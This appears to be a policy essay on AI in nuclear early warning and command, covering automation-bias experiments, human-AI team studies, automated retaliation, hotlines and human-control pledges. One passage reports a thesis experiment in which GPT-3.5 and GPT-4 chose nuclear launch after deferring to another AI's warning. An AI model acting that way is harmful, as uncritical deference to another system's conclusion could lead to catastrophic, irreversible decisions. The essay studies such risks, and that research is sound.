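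In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of aversion. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement. Stress can therefore make people ignore a machine's output as well as follow it.

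A good record tends to increase automation bias. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more such errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. This can cancel out part of the benefit of a better machine:

false warnings accepted = false warnings given × share that people accept

Improving a warning system's accuracy can lead its operators to accept false warnings more often. Suppose a system gives a false warning of attack once every 100 days and its operators reject nine out of ten of these warnings. They then accept one every 1,000 days. Engineers improve the system so that it gives a false warning only once every 500 days. Because the operators now rarely see it fail, they reject only one false warning in five, and so accept one every 625 days.

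Rank also matters, because a junior officer who doubts the software may have to contradict the commander who ordered its use. Kahn and colleagues point out that if senior officers write standing procedures that make staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies, the fault lies with those officers. Improving the operator's psychology would not correct it.

### An experiment modelled on Petrov's alarm

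Petrov had reason to doubt his satellite system because he knew it was new. A survey experiment for an undergraduate thesis tested what people do when the machine instead has an excellent record. Its 113 participants each read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, described by 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first with nuclear weapons. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched.

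In the fifth crisis the indicators did not suggest a high risk. Two of the three groups also saw an assessment, supposedly from a military AI system, that put the chance of a launch at 67% and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Share that launched nuclear weapons in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI advice | 8.8% |
| AI advice, reliable in the first four crises | 31.4% |
| AI advice, clearly wrong in one of the first four crises | 9.1% |

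The AI based its assessment on the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so they had no reason to think it had information they lacked. A good record over just four crises more than tripled the rate of launches, but a single visible failure removed the effect.

The percentages fit 3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44, so the result would have changed considerably if a few people had chosen differently. About two-thirds of participants reported no significant relevant expertise. No group received the same assessment from a human expert, and some participants might have followed any confident adviser. The experiment also had no final crisis in which the AI was right and the indicators were misleading, so it did not test whether people who had seen the AI fail would ignore a correct warning too.

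Officers in a real warning centre might defer to software less than survey participants did, because the real stakes would make them more careful. But they might also defer more, because their software would process far more data than they could read in the time available. That would make trusting it more reasonable and its mistakes harder to spot.

### Civilians, cadets and soldiers

The largest earlier experiment used a simpler task. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then saw advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer.

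Participants with moderate knowledge and experience of AI relied on it most. Their estimated chance of changing their answer after AI advice was 25%, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. These figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance rather than error. Participants also relied more on advice in the harder rounds, when they had less time and the aircraft were less visible, and less if they had done well during practice. They followed a human adviser more often than an AI when the adviser was described as extensively tested and trained, but followed the AI more often when the adviser was described as still in testing.

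In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, the cadets changed their answer to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9.0%. These percentages are of all trials in those rounds, including the roughly half in which the AI's advice was correct. Counting only trials in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

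Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively, while the civilians hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. A designer would want the cadets' pattern, but the comparison doesn't show that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers who had chosen a military career, and they took part three years after the civilians. They were also students with no command experience.

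Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. Cadets rejected correct advice in about 44% of trials and civilians in about 45%. These figures probably exaggerate aversion to AI advice, because the analysis seems to include trials in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it. Each cadet had five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, so there should be about 524 cadet trials with AI advice. The analysis includes 516, which suggests that it covers nearly all of them.

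Experiments with serving soldiers give more direct evidence of distrust. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used to recommend military targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports that participants showed algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), they approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

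These results seem to conflict with reports from the war in Gaza. According to the European Leadership Network, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that people sometimes took only 20 seconds to check a target suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Their account remains largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting was probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, soldiers who distrusted the system in an experiment might still have approved its suggestions quickly in the war because they were ordered to.

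Senior officers say they want some control over AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports a 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about hypothetical military AI systems. On a scale from zero to one, their average trust was 0.68 for systems that shared control with people and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. It rose to 0.70 for the most precise systems. Trust differed little by rank. The survey measured attitudes, and an officer who is sceptical in a survey may still defer to a machine with a perfect record when there are only minutes to decide.

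### What people and AI achieve together

Research outside the military can compare people, machines and combinations of the two on tasks with known answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect and pool results from 420 papers on generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (average score of one group − average score of the other) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

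People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons also measured the AI alone. In those, the person and AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than whichever of the two did better alone, so on average it would have been better to let the stronger one work without the other.

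An earlier analysis by the same researchers, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), had found a similar loss of 0.23, mostly with older kinds of AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) found that combinations of humans and AI gained 0.46 over the better of the two when people were stronger at the task, and lost 0.54 when the AI was stronger. People who are better than the AI can often tell when to listen to it, but those who are worse tend to overrule it at the wrong times.

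This doesn't justify letting a sufficiently accurate AI decide alone about nuclear use, even if it could for other decisions. Nobody can show that the AI is the better judge, because there are no real nuclear attacks to test it on. An average score also counts every error equally, but one mistaken launch could outweigh any number of correct answers. A person who slightly lowers the average may still be worth having if they can stop the rare disastrous error.

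Dividing the work may help. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although their analysis can't show that the division caused the improvement. For nuclear warning, software could sort tracks and check for failing sensors while officers judged whether an attack made sense in the circumstances. In the same 2024 analysis, combinations of people and AI did worse on decisions and better on creating content, according to MIT Sloan. This gives some support to using a language model to suggest explanations that advisers have overlooked, and letting people choose between them.

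The average result may also reflect how researchers run their experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When the AI explained its advice but participants got no feedback, combinations scored 0.31 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. When participants got both explanations and feedback, combinations scored about 0.3 higher, though this estimate rests on only 24 comparisons and its range of uncertainty includes no gain. None of the studies randomly assigned people to receive feedback. Still, it makes sense that explanations help mainly when people can learn which ones to believe.

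### Why breast screening is an easier case

Breast screening shows how well AI support can work. A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read by radiologists with AI support or by the usual two radiologists without it. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, without giving more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI support reduced the work of reading scans by 44%.

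Cancer screening, like missile warning, means searching many images for something rare, and both misses and false alarms do harm. But radiologists get far better feedback. They read thousands of scans a year. Follow-up tests soon reveal whether a suspicious scan showed cancer, and some missed cancers are found before the next screening. A hospital can use these results to learn where the AI is weak, teach its staff when to overrule it and stop using it if it gets worse.

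Missile warning crews can usually find out later whether an object was a missile, but they learn much less about recognising a nuclear attack. An officer who relied on experience alone would learn to dismiss every warning of an attack, as would a program trained only on past false alarms. Presidents don't have even this one-sided experience.

The Swedish trial is good evidence for AI in routine work such as sorting tracks, where people can check the results, but weak evidence for AI advice on whether to retaliate. A radiologist's false alarm normally leads to more tests, which can correct the mistake, whereas a president cannot recall missiles after launching them.

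### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, a strike hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Agahi puts the death toll at more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, and cites the strike as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them.

The role of AI is disputed. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Maven, a targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model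 Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web.

The explanations in the press reports call for different remedies. If the intelligence was out of date, careful people without AI might have made the same mistake. The remedy is then to show how old each source is and require a fresh check. If someone gave a warning and others ignored it, the problem was who had the authority to stop the strike. If reviewers had evidence that the building was a school but accepted the system's recommendation anyway, the explanation would be automation bias. All three could have contributed.

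By 26 November the Pentagon had still not released its findings, so the public does not know what the system displayed, how long anyone spent checking the target or whether anyone objected. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but many teams may have worked at once, so the average doesn't show how much time each target received. Until the findings are public, Minab is a strong reason to investigate how people use these systems, but not proof that automation bias caused the deaths. It also shows that having a human make the final decision does not guarantee that anyone checked the evidence well.

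### Designing for disagreement

A warning officer could record a judgement before seeing the software's assessment. Participants in the aircraft experiments did this, and most kept their answer when the AI was wrong. But those experiments had no group that saw the advice first, so they can't show whether the order mattered. Answering first could also make people stick to a mistaken answer. Choosing no, medium or high confidence before the AI's rating appears would take only seconds of the three minutes that warning teams have. The choice would be independent of the AI only if the officer could see sensor data that the AI had not filtered.

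The display should show what each sensor has detected, how uncertain the assessment is, how old each source is and what the software has not checked, because a fluent paragraph about why an attack is likely gives an officer little to verify. In the Israeli experiments, more detail removed people's preference for human over AI information, but this doesn't show that they became better at rejecting a bad target. Research that Kahn and colleagues cite suggests that the most effective designs encourage people to verify the advice independently, while explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

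Human-like language adds another danger. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, argue that people who think a language model reasons and deliberates as a person does will defer to it more readily. Leaders may also treat it as if it could share responsibility for a war. The paper doesn't test this experimentally, but the precaution is easy to take. The software can present its output as a calculation from listed sources, without "I believe" or "I recommend".

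There is less evidence for adding a dissenting assessment. A second experiment in the thesis modelled on Petrov's alarm replaced the human participants with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Without AI advice, neither model launched nuclear weapons in the fifth crisis. When they saw the warning from the AI with a perfect record, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four out of ten. Both models are now old, but the experiment illustrates a mistake that designers could still make. A second model that reads the first one's conclusion may repeat it. The dissenting assessment should come from a person or a different model that has seen only the underlying data. It should also name a fact that would settle the disagreement, because officers will soon ignore an objection that appears with every alert.

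The evidence for training is stronger. In the thesis, participants who had seen one obvious AI failure launched about as rarely as those without AI advice. The cadets' results also suggest that training helps, although West Point's teaching is only one possible cause. A short introductory course could do harm if it gives people just enough knowledge to feel confident, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with middling knowledge relied on AI the most. Their survey compared different people at one time, so it doesn't show what happens as a person learns. Exercises should include cases in which the AI is right and the officer's first impression is wrong, or training may replace automation bias with aversion to AI. They should also give officers the correct answer afterwards, because officers learn so little from real alarms.

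Finally, officers need a protected right to refuse. According to Chatham House, Petrov's superiors officially reprimanded him for not following protocol, even though he had been right. An officer who expects the same treatment has a reason to pass on a doubtful warning and let someone else take responsibility. The rules could allow any member of a warning team to report "no confidence" without first proving that the software is wrong, and require that the objection reach the president with the warning. Silence should never count as agreement, because the officer may have run out of time to respond.

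The drawback of this protection is that an officer could wrongly dismiss a real attack. No experiment has measured how much a protected right to refuse changes what officers do in a nuclear crisis. Commanders could find out by running unannounced exercises in which the software is sometimes wrong and counting how many officers object. They would have to keep the exercise data off the live warning system, or they could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979.

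## Allowing for how the other side reacts

A tool can improve every decision one government makes and still leave war as likely as before, because rival governments react to it. They will judge the tool by what they can observe, which is mostly outside the nuclear system. Scharre and Depp report that nuclear AI is "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, where work continues on protecting nuclear networks from cyberattack but the main effort goes into planning, intelligence analysis and conventional operations. A rival that sees AI speed up an air campaign has to guess what the same technology would do in a nuclear crisis.

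### Where the saved minutes go

Faster software could save at most three minutes on Blair's timeline. In *AI Should Help Nuclear Decision-Makers but Not Make Decisions*, Higgins (2025) wants leaders to use any time saved to make better decisions, but warns that states may instead rush to automate and respond faster. The table shows both outcomes, assuming software saves all three minutes.

| Minutes after launch | Blair's timeline | Saved time goes to deliberation | Saved time goes to speed |
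|---|---|---|---|
| The president starts to deliberate | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| Radar teams finish confirming the attack | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| The president gives the order | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| Land-based missiles leave their silos | 22–27 | 22–27 | 19–24 |
| Time to deliberate | 7 minutes | 10 minutes | 7 minutes |

Software can't speed up the radar check, which always ends at minute 15. If the check showed that the alarm was false, a president who had used the time saved by software to deliberate would still have two minutes left. A president who had used it to act sooner would have given the order a minute earlier, and officers would have about four minutes to cancel it before the first missile launched.

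Which of these happens depends largely on which weapons a state wants to save. By Blair's figures, the last American silo missile leaves at minute 27, just when the first Russian warheads may explode, so a planner who wants every silo missile to escape has good reason to launch three minutes earlier, while one who relies on submarines does not. SIPRI (2025) notes that France has no launch-on-warning policy and that China and India typically store warheads away from their launchers in peacetime. These states would take longer to launch, which leaves more time to discover an AI error.

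That difference may be shrinking. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) notes that India now keeps some Agni missiles in sealed canisters, so it can leave the warheads attached. It also quotes a retired Chinese missile officer who says China can retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons land.

A state that keeps the launch-on-warning option could protect the extra minutes by forbidding any launch order until radar has had time to confirm the attack. The rule would also have to cover the case where an attacker destroys or jams the radars first, and critics would say it makes the radars an obvious target. Without a rule like this, though, the people who run the forces will probably build the fastest launch procedure they can.

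Neighbouring states may have less than a minute to assess an incoming missile. During the conflict of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at a Pakistani air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said that the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use AI to respond faster. But a BrahMos would look much the same on radar whatever it carried, so AI would mostly help Pakistan guess faster. Pakistan would gain more from command posts and weapons that could survive the strike, because its leaders could then wait to see what the missile did.

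### Fear for the second-strike force

SIPRI describes how AI that helps one state find another's nuclear weapons could also raise the risk of war from both sides. If the state being tracked thinks its missiles and submarines have become easy to find, it may fire them early in a crisis to avoid losing them. The state doing the tracking may become bolder about attacking the other's nuclear forces, even with conventional weapons, if it trusts its own tracking.

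Decision support is part of this problem because the software that combines satellite images and radar to check a warning resembles the software that would combine them to follow a mobile launcher. A rival cannot tell from outside which job the software does. If it fears that its launchers are being tracked, it may put more missiles on alert, adopt launch on warning, build more warheads or let lower-ranking officers order a launch, whether or not the tracking works. Any of these would make the rival's next false alarm more dangerous, and the state that installed the software to avoid a mistaken war would then face a greater chance of one.

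Several countries show signs of such fear. Su and colleagues cite researchers at Tsinghua University who wrote in 2018 that China and Russia were increasingly worried about technology for tracking mobile launchers. SIPRI thinks concern about advanced American conventional weapons is probably one reason for China's nuclear build-up. There is worry in the United States too, where a 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued for putting missiles on trucks because AI and new sensors might expose American submarines. Australia, Britain and the United States have worked on AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines.

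Conventional attacks on nuclear forces have already happened. In 2024 and 2025, Ukrainian drones, some with AI guidance, damaged Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. Russia's November 2024 doctrine includes drone strikes among the aerial attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so such attacks do not automatically lead to nuclear war. But Russia has a large arsenal and could withstand the losses. A state with a few dozen launchers might react differently.

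### Why tracking is harder than it sounds

To disarm a rival, an attacker must find nearly all of its weapons at about the same time. Suppose a rival has ten submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the others. The chance of finding all ten is only about 35% (0.9^10), so at least one would survive to fire nearly two times out of three. Against a country that keeps a single submarine at sea, as Britain and France often do, the attacker would have a 90% chance of success. This fits SIPRI's judgement that large, varied arsenals will probably remain survivable in the near term while smaller forces, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

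A 90% chance is far higher than anything now in prospect. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined technologies that might expose submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics. Only AI that processes passive sonar, which listens for a submarine's own noise, improved detection, and the gains were gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

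Missiles on land are easier to see but also easier to hide. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* lists decoys, camouflage, tunnels, movement at night and attacks on search satellites as countermeasures. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, accept that new technology could allow persistent tracking of submarines and launchers, but add that it could also help the side being tracked with deception, communications and warning of attack.

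The opposing case depends more on cost than on sensors. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* gives the example of a $1 million missile and a $10 million interceptor. At those prices the defender would lose an arms race, but a country far ahead in AI might automate so much design and production that the ratio reversed. It could then strike first and shoot down whatever the enemy launched with its surviving weapons. The argument holds only if the lead lasts, because cheaper production on both sides would leave the ratio unchanged.

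Pimpale makes a similar case in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*. The present American missile defence, by his figures, has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of success. If one were fired at each incoming warhead, they would stop about 24. The proposed alternative includes thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space. A rival could watch them being deployed and would have time to respond.

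Pimpale also points out that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrison in peacetime, where an attacker already knows roughly where they are. Tracking therefore matters only after the launchers disperse, a point often missed in the debate about tracking. This gives a frightened government a reason to disperse them early in a crisis, and an opponent could easily mistake that for preparation to attack.

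Sanchez's conclusion about submarines is the best-supported part of this debate, though a forecast covering decades could easily be wrong when AI is changing so quickly. The conclusion may also do little to reassure governments. Navies keep their best detection methods secret, and a government ordering submarines that will serve for 40 years has to plan for the pessimistic case. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) found that the United States, China and Russia were all sharply increasing spending on finding mobile missiles, and predicted that more dangerous crises and arms races would follow. A rival can see that spending much more easily than it can tell whether the methods work.

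### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government that fears for its leaders or its weapons could also automate retaliation. The Soviet Union partly automated its own with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system worked once activated. Sensors for radiation, ground shock and air pressure monitored Soviet territory for nuclear explosions. If they detected one, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

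Perimeter may have made leaders less likely to fire on an uncertain warning, since they had less need to do so if they knew that retaliation would follow their deaths. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs a similar system because new weapons leave so little time to respond. Submarines that can survive a first strike provide much of the same assurance without such a system, as long as orders can reach them.

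Schwartz and Horowitz consider a more aggressive use, in which a leader hands a machine the decision to start a nuclear war in order to make the threat believable. A threat to start a nuclear war against a nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. That would not stop a computer unless its programmers had designed it to. The leader is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, so that the other driver has to swerve. People would still have to build the machine, turn it on and refrain from overriding it, so the threat works only if the target thinks they might do all three.

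They tested the idea on British members of the public and members of Parliament (MPs). In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there. In one version, Putin keeps the decision whether to launch. In the other, an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early warning detects a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

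| Effect of automating the threat | 800 members of the public, 2023 | About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear use seems more likely if NATO acts | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39% in both versions |
| Less support for NATO action | Yes | Not statistically significant | Yes, by about 9 points |
| A nuclear accident seems more likely | Yes, by 13 points | Yes | Not statistically significant |

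In the first survey, 20% strongly opposed NATO action when the threat was automated, compared with 11% when it was not, but between 42% and 47% still supported action. The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Because there were few MPs, each read both versions in random order.

In theory, automation works by making a threat more believable, but the MPs became more willing to back down without finding the threat any more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to explain a retreat to voters. They did not test either explanation. Confirmation from intelligence agencies that the machine was on also removed the doubt that would matter most in a real crisis. On this evidence, automation can probably make a nuclear threat somewhat more effective,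 but nobody knows how much it would influence a cabinet with its own advisers and nuclear weapons.

Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems, and the case against them is strong. An automated system has no officer like Petrov to judge that a warning is false. Perimeter at least waited for nuclear explosions and then left the decision to an officer, while the machine in the scenario would act on a warning alone. The imaginary sensor from the earlier calculations gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If it were connected directly to the missiles for a 30-day crisis, it would have about a 0.3% chance of starting a nuclear war by mistake. A real crisis over Estonia would also put many aircraft in the air that the sensor could misread, and a hacker working for a third country might trigger a launch on purpose.

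Speed makes errors harder to stop. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading wiped about $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes. The market recovered, but the destruction caused by a mistaken nuclear strike would be permanent.

Engineers could add an override or a delay, but either would weaken the threat, because the target has to believe that nobody can stop the machine. The danger of an accident also helps the side making the threat, because fear of one gives the target another reason to give way. A government that wants this kind of leverage therefore has little reason to make the system safe. Schwartz and Horowitz, in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), worry most about a country such as Russia using automation to shield an invasion. The United States, Britain, France and China have to some degree promised to keep people in control of nuclear use, but Russia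 has not.

### Hotlines and notices that reach the right person

Several of these dangers come from one government guessing what another is doing, and asking is often easier. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *To the Point of Failure* (2022) credits such links with reducing nuclear risks even when arms control was out of reach, and finds that regular use builds trust. Routine use also teaches officials how to use the line before they need it in a crisis.

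It is hard to say whether today's hotlines would work. In July 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology's *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* called on the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France to disclose the status of their existing hotlines and set dates for fixing the gaps. Technical repairs would not be enough. The institute's *Securing the Signal* (2025) lists missing rules and the deliberate use of hotlines for coercion or misinformation as causes of failure, along with impersonation by AI, stolen credentials and cyber or electronic attack.

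The institute's CATALINK project, launched in 2019, would give the leaders of all nuclear-armed states a shared communication channel. *Last Chance* (Nautilus Institute, 2020) describes an early design intended to have "radical simplicity", with as few components as possible, and to supplement existing hotlines rather than replace them. Later work has looked at mesh networks, in which each device can relay messages for the others so that no single broken link cuts off a capital. As of July 2026, CATALINK was still only a design. The obstacle is political, since no group of nuclear-armed states has agreed to install it.

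The channel's simplicity is a good reason to keep AI out of it. Engineers on both sides have to inspect the equipment and satisfy themselves that it contains nothing hidden. This is feasible for a small device with published code but close to impossible for a large language model.

Notices of exercises and missile tests also need no AI. They help because a warning officer who knows about an exercise can start from a lower estimate of the chance of attack. But the notice has to reach that officer, and Norway's 1995 notice to Moscow did not reach the warning officers there. Governments could test for this by sending a routine notice and asking the other side to confirm that a named warning centre has it. Su and colleagues also suggest hotlines for incidents involving AI, which they think would be especially useful to India and Pakistan. An officer could use the hotline to tell the other side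 quickly that a drone had strayed because of a software fault, though the other side would have to decide whether to believe it.

### Where AI could help the two sides communicate

Translation is the most promising use. In July 1945 Japan's prime minister answered an Allied demand for surrender with the word *mokusatsu*, which can mean either "withhold comment" or "treat with contempt". The Allies took it as a rejection. Chatham House says it is unclear how directly this affected American decisions, but cites the episode to show how dangerous a misreading can be when tension is high. A language model could translate a message in seconds and list the other meanings of an ambiguous phrase, a step that a tired interpreter might skip.

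The receiving government should still have a human translator read the original text, since two offices using the same model would share its mistakes. It should also keep translation separate from advice, because in Touchent's experiment, changing the language of a prompt changed whether some models recommended a nuclear launch.

Authentication should rely mostly on cryptography. A Russian prankster once reached Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, by telephone while posing as the UN secretary-general, and AI can now imitate a leader's face and voice far more convincingly. Participants at a workshop described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* wanted cryptographic proof of origin at every stage of a message. However good the imitation, an impostor cannot produce a valid digital signature without stealing the sender's secret key. Detection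 software can only estimate how likely a recording is to be fake. It is more useful outside the official channel, for example when an unsigned video of a leader announcing an attack appears online.

### Lower alert levels and plain statements

Lowering alert levels would give leaders far more time than any software would. If a state stores its warheads away from its missiles, or removes parts that the missiles need to fire, a launch takes hours or longer, so a 15-minute false alarm can't cause one. For a state with submarines safely at sea, this is the most reliable way to ensure that leaders use extra time to deliberate.

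Lower alert can add to the danger in a crisis, because if both sides start putting warheads back on missiles, each may hurry to finish first, and launchers that stay in garrison are easy targets. Lower alert is therefore safest for forces whose loss a state could accept, and it works better if the two sides agree beforehand how each will respond if the other starts raising its alert level again. A government that advertises its skill at finding submarines makes it harder for a rival to lower its alert level, because the rival will fear that its forces can be tracked.

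Governments can also tell each other what their AI does not do. Higgins proposes that governments define their terms and publish doctrines for AI in nuclear systems, and Su and colleagues suggest national declarations. In November 2024, China and the United States agreed that people must control the use of nuclear weapons, which Scharre and Depp call a valuable first step. That agreement leaves open most of what a rival fears. It would be more useful for a state to declare that no AI system can send or authenticate a launch order, that AI alone cannot raise the alert level, and that the state has not used faster assessment so that it could launch sooner. The state need not reveal how sensitive its alarms are, since that would help an attacker evade them.

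A government can easily declare that people control the launch, so a suspicious rival may give the declaration little weight unless there is some way to check it. But the government's own officers and contractors would then have to break a published rule to connect the software to the missiles. A leader who wants to frighten an opponent with automation would weaken that threat by making the declaration, and Schwartz and Horowitz expect some states to stay deliberately vague. It would be useful to know before a crisis which governments refuse to make such a declaration.

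## Setting limits on AI in nuclear command and checking that they hold

Nearly all governments that have made public promises about AI and nuclear weapons have promised human control, but their promises differ. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a paper to a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 treaty that bars most states from nuclear weapons and commits its parties to pursue disarmament. The table compares that paper with later statements, using wording from the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* and from the documents themselves.

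| Date | Who made the statement | What people must control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain and France | All actions "critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
| October 2022 | United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | The same, for a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use |
| 2024 | States endorsing the outcome of a summit on military AI in South Korea, including the United States and Pakistan | The same as in the 2022 paper |
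| November 2024 | China and the United States | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | US Congress, in the annual defence act | The execution of a president's decision, which must require "positive human actions" |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those with AI |

The 2022 wording includes the word "informing", so it covers software that sorts radar tracks or summarises intelligence. The Chinese-American statement covers only the decision itself, so a government could keep that promise while AI produced everything the leader read beforehand. Congress addressed what happens after the decision, but its text is a statement of policy, which gives commanders a principle but no procedure for following it.

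Russia has made no comparable promise. The commander of its land-based missile forces said in December 2024 that replacing a human in a decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical", because nobody had fully studied the technology. His judgement is about present technology, so he could change it as AI improves. Su and colleagues found in 2025 that India, Israel and North Korea had no clear official position either.

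Some states without nuclear weapons dislike the promise for a different reason. Their officials have said in closed meetings that stressing human control could make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. According to Su and colleagues, the United States left the principle of human control out of the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI when it sought other governments' support.

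### The UN resolution and the 2026 NPT conference

In autumn 2025 Mexico proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command (Reaching Critical Will, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*). Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, calls it the General Assembly's first attempt to address the subject. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, and the full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions each time.

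The United Nations lists the resolution's opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained. China is not among the opponents, so it must have abstained.

The UN General Assembly's non-binding resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI until nuclear weapons no longer exist. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines ruling out AI that starts a decision on nuclear use by itself, and to explain voluntarily how they will carry them out.

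Britain and France voted against the resolution even though it quotes their own pledge. Its wider scope may partly explain their votes, since it covers whole command systems and calls for published doctrines. Klare links the American vote to the Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI. The US delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" when explaining its vote against a companion resolution on military AI.

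Supporters of human control tried again at the NPT's eleventh review conference, which brought diplomats from 130 states to New York from late April to 22 May 2026. Sethi and Samudra (2026), in *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, report unusually broad early support for a paragraph on human control. Its backers included Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland, South Korea and the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries. Russia, which had been one of only nine opponents in the General Assembly, objected that the paragraph was unnecessary, and the drafters removed it. NPT review conferences adopt their final documents by consensus, so one government can block wording that nearly all the others accept.

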